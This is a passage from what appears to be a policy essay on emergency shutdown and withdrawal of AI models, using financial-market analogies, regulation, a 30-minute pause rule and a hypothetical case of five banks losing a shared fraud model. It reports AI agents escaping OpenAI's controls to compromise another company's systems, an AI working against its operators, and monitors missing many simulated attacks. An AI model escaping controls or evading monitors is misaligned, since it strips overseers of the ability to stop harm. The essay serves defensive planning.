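The right response also depends on the cause. If many AI systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a flash crash, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that separate the systems and reset quickly. If an AI is working against its operators, the response should proceed in deliberate steps. More senior people authorise each successive step, which stays in force until they have verified that the threat is over.

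Nothing in the trading record resembles Class 2. Cutting power on that scale could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would generally not let an automatic trigger do it, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher also summarises other extreme options studied by Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, including using other AI programs against the one out of control, shutting down the internet, and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high above the Earth to disable electronics. Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the internet particularly difficult.

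The classes rank a response by the infrastructure it closes, but a response that closes very little can still affect many people. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 without anyone closing a network or a power station, so the withdrawal would probably count as Class 0, even though every user lost the model. For a withdrawal like this, a planner would also need to rank the stages by who relies on each service and how good their fallback is.

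### Who decides, and on what evidence

Knight Capital's staff spent 45 minutes looking for a fault because nobody had a clear instruction to disconnect the router first. A shutdown plan for an AI model should name the people who can order a stop and let them order it before anyone has found the cause.

The EU's AI Act contains such a rule, which will bind companies once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Developers must design those systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

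The rule covers one system at a time, so it doesn't settle who may withdraw a model that thousands of companies use. It also leaves out some uses that many people rely on. For example, the Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring, but that entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

Having someone in charge doesn't help much without an agreed point at which to act. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write down how a warning reaches senior decision-makers and practise the process regularly.

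OpenAI has since adopted a threshold for its own research. In 2026, AI agents escaped its intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new procedure in which automated monitors page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

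With a deadline, responders who are still unsure when the time runs out pause by default, and they don't have to prove that something is wrong. CME's managers instead kept waiting for a repair that always seemed close.

The rule covers training and testing in which models use tools, as well as all tool use by Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. Pausing an experiment mainly delays OpenAI's work and costs it money. If the company applied the same rule to a model that hospitals use, pausing the model over a false alarm at 3 a.m. could do more harm than the behaviour that set off the alarm, so each service would need its own deadline. The monitoring also takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

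A fast system can also do a lot in half an hour. Citigroup mistakenly sold $1.4 billion of shares in less than 15 minutes. Axios reports that OpenAI aims to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems, but those depend on monitors that reliably detect trouble. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in all ten.

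An operator can add limits that don't require a monitor to judge what the model is doing. For example, a cap on how much money an agent can move in an hour works like the hard blocks that trading firms put on order size. It can't prevent every kind of harm, but it limits the damage while people decide what to do.

In June, members of the AI Consortium proposed a sequence for firms to follow when an AI system's output goes wrong. According to the Bank of England, the firm identifies the type of failure, looks for the signals that reveal it, decides what minimum evidence it needs for a diagnosis, and applies a control it has already defined.

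Deciding whether to publish the trigger is harder, because traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, and customers who expect to lose a model may rush to finish their work or flood a rival with requests. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically once market indicators reach set levels. This trigger has the opposite effect, because a bank that expects a loan has less reason to sell in a hurry. A developer might similarly calm its customers by announcing the trigger and the replacement service together.

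### Dealing with unfinished work

A kill switch can leave a market maker with only half of a hedge in place. Shutting down AI agents partway through long tasks can cause the same kind of problem in almost any business. For example, if an agent is stopped after it cancels a customer's old insurance policy but before it buys the new one, the customer has no cover.

The simplest protection is to put the steps in a safe order. If the agent buys the new policy before cancelling the old one, a shutdown between the two steps leaves the customer paying for both policies for a while, which is wasteful but easy to fix. Where no order is safe, the operator can let the agent finish its current task and refuse to give it new ones, if the shutdown can safely wait a few minutes.

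The firm also needs a record of completed steps that it can read while the model is off. When Intercontinental Exchange failed in November 2026, it had to ask customers to check their own records of orders and trades. A firm that loses an AI agent without such a record might pay the same invoice twice, or assume the agent had paid it and never pay it. If each action has a unique number, and the receiving system rejects any number it has already received, the firm can safely retry an action.

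### Fallbacks and restarts

Tokyo's exchange and CME both had fallbacks that they did not use on the day. A firm that relies on an AI model could run a small share of its real work through its fallback every week to test it. Staff would keep their skills, and the firm would learn how much the fallback can handle.

Some fallbacks are too expensive for one firm to build alone. Breeden asked whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. Breeden was discussing cyberattacks, but the idea would also suit a bank that has lost its AI supplier. It would work less well if every bank used the same supplier, because the bank meant to help would have lost its AI too.

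In one respect, an AI model should be easier to restart than an exchange. Most of its users don't need one another, so the developer can restore the service gradually. An exchange has to bring all its traders back at the same time because they trade with each other.

OpenAI did this with its research after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped any run of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then checked each remaining project before letting it resume. Weeks later, many Astra projects were still waiting, and safety projects had priority.

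Gruetzemacher proposes that systems return in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone, and that circuit breakers disconnect the AI if the breaker itself fails. In a payment system, the breaker should disconnect only the model. A bank can arrange this by passing a payment to a simpler program whenever the model takes more than, say, two seconds to respond.

### Five banks lose their fraud model

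Suppose five banks of equal size use the same AI model to check outgoing payments for fraud. Together they send 500,000 payments an hour, and criminals try to steal €100,000 an hour through them. The model holds suspicious payments for staff to review. Each bank has also kept an older program that has two settings and applies fixed rules, such as holding any large payment to a new recipient. All the numbers are invented.

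| Check | Payments held per hour | Fraud caught | Fraud that gets through per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 1,000 | 80% | €20,000 |
| Old rules, strict | 5,000 | 60% | €40,000 |
| Old rules, loose | 2,000 | 40% | €60,000 |
| None | 0 | 0% | €100,000 |

At 9 a.m. the model's developer learns that it has done serious damage at an unrelated company, where it was allowed to run software by itself. The developer decides to withdraw the model everywhere. The fraud service looks much less dangerous because it can only return a score, so the developer gives the banks six hours before the withdrawal.

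| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The developer blocks the model from running software anywhere and tells the banks that fraud checks will end at 3 p.m. |
| 10:00 | The banks run the old rules beside the model, without acting on the results, to see how many payments each setting would hold |
| 11:00 | The banks choose the loose setting and call in extra reviewers |
| 12:00 | One bank switches to the old rules and keeps the model as a backup |
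| 13:00 | Two more banks switch |
| 14:00 | The last two banks switch |
| 15:00 | The developer stops the model. The old rules check any payment still waiting for a score, and reviewers keep working through the payments already held |

The banks choose the loose setting because their reviewers could not keep up with the strict one. Reviewers normally clear 1,000 payments an hour, or 2,000 with overtime and borrowed colleagues. Under the strict setting, the queue would grow by 3,000 payments an hour, and by 9 p.m. 18,000 customers would be waiting. The strict setting is a better check but works less well as a fallback, and the banks might not discover this until too late if they had never run it on a full day's payments.

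Once all five banks have switched, an extra €40,000 of fraud gets through each hour. Because they switch in stages, the extra fraud before 3 p.m. comes to €72,000. If the developer had stopped the model without warning at 9 a.m., and the banks had needed three hours to get the old, loose rules working, they would have had to either let every payment through unchecked until noon or hold them all. Letting them through would have brought the extra fraud by 3 p.m. to €360,000, including what got past the old rules after noon. Holding them would have delayed 1.5 million payments, the outcome the Consortium members worried about.

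The six hours of notice therefore prevent €288,000 of fraud, but they also leave the fraud service running. If that service had more than about a 0.07% chance of causing €400 million of harm before 3 p.m., the expected harm would outweigh the saving. This threshold would be higher if the saving included the trouble that delayed payments cause, but the notice makes sense only if the developer can separate the fraud service from the dangerous use.

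If it can't, the model has to stop at once, and the banks' preparation matters more. Switching automatically to the loose rules reduces the extra fraud committed by 3 p.m. from €360,000 to €240,000, provided the banks find enough reviewers. It also keeps payments from getting stuck waiting for the stopped model's answer. But the five banks might not find enough temporary reviewers if they all look on the same morning. Criminals may also notice that all five have weaker checks and attempt fraud more often.

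Once the developer has fixed the model and offers it again, the banks should run it alongside the old rules for a day or two before acting on its scores, because the fix may have changed which payments it flags. They can then switch back to it one at a time, starting with the bank whose reviewers have the longest queue.

### Would planning for shutdown slow adoption?

Keeping a fallback costs money, and much of the saving from AI comes from getting rid of the system it replaces. Suppose the five banks spend €3 million a year maintaining the old rules and training reviewers. Over the ten busy hours of each day, the loose rules stop €400,000 of fraud that would get through with no checks. They would save €4 million in a ten-day withdrawal, so the spending would pay for itself only if such a withdrawal happened at least once every 16 months. On fraud losses alone, a bank that expects one every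 ten years would be better off closing the old program and spending the money elsewhere.

The objection is stronger for a firm whose rivals don't prepare. Danielsson and Uthemann expect competition to work against any limit on AI adoption, and a fallback that almost never gets used is easy to cut. Patients, borrowers and other customers may also lose if useful tools arrive later or cost more.

But the bank's calculation omits most of the benefit of stopping a faulty model, because the people the model would harm are often not the bank's customers. A good fallback lowers the cost of stopping the model, so stopping it is justified at a lower probability of harm, as in the earlier trading example. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that governments are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable.

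Nagaraj and Lee reach a related result for cyberattacks. In their model, each firm spends too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to other firms that an attack on it would also affect. A requirement on all firms would correct some of this underspending and remove the advantage a firm gains by cutting its fallback first.

Such a requirement can be narrow. Someone who uses AI to tidy up e-mails needs no shutdown plan. UK financial regulation already has a category of important business services, whose disruption could threaten financial stability or a firm's soundness. Regulators could ask for rehearsed fallbacks only where AI supports one of these services. Firms may adopt AI sooner if they know they can go back to working without it, though there is little evidence on this either way.

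Making shutdowns less disruptive could also lead to more of them. If officials believe that withdrawing a model does little harm, they may order it on weak evidence, and users lose the model's help each time. One safeguard would be to require the authority that orders a withdrawal to publish its reasons and set a date for reviewing the decision. Users would then know when to expect news, unlike Fable 5's users.
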